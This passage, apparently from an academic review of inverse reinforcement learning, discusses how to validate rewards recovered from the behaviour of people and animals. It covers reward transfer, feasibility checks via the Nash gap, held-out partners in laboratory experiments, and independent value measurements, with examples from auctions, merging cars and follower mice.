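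Other evidence on transfer is mixed. In Fu and colleagues' auctions, only the reward with the rules built in transferred well to new bidders. A reward transfers better than a policy only if the reward's form or the data determines its values in the new situation.

### Data from people and animals

The true reward of real drivers, shoppers or mice is unknown, so researchers cannot compute a correlation with it, a true return or the Nash gap in the true game. They can compute the Nash gap of the recorded behaviour under the recovered reward, but this tests only whether the reward is feasible, and a constant reward is always feasible.

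Predicting behaviour in new situations is still possible, and the stag hunt table suggests how to design the test. It is better to hold back whole partners or environments than random rounds, which reveal little. In a laboratory, an experimenter can pair a person with a computer partner and give it the policy for which the candidate rewards lead to the most different predictions. The person also has to know how the partner behaves. Otherwise, as discussed in the previous section, a failed prediction may reflect the person's wrong belief about the partner rather than a wrong reward. Showing the person the partner's past choices, or asking what they expect, would reduce this risk.

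Rarely visited states need deliberate attention because the demonstrations contain little data on them, which is also why copied policies fail there. An experimenter can start drivers in simulated situations that the road recordings lack, which is the practical equivalent of querying the expert. Similarly, an experimenter can place mice in an unusual position and watch what they do.

Researchers can also check statistics that their method did not fit. Mehr and colleagues' model of merging cars, for example, predicted positions well but left too large a gap to the car behind. Repeating the inference with a different solution concept, temperature or selection rule requires no new data. Even without knowing the true weights, researchers would see large changes in the estimates, like those that Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath found when they varied their explorer's beliefs. Stable estimates are weaker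 evidence, because all the variants may share the same wrong assumption.

Independent measurements of value would help most. The advertisers in Nekipelov and colleagues' data presumably have some idea what a click is worth to them, and researchers could survey them. An experimenter could test whether the follower mice in Zhang and colleagues' recordings valued closeness itself or only the food by pairing the same animals when there is no food to earn and recording whether the followers still stay close.
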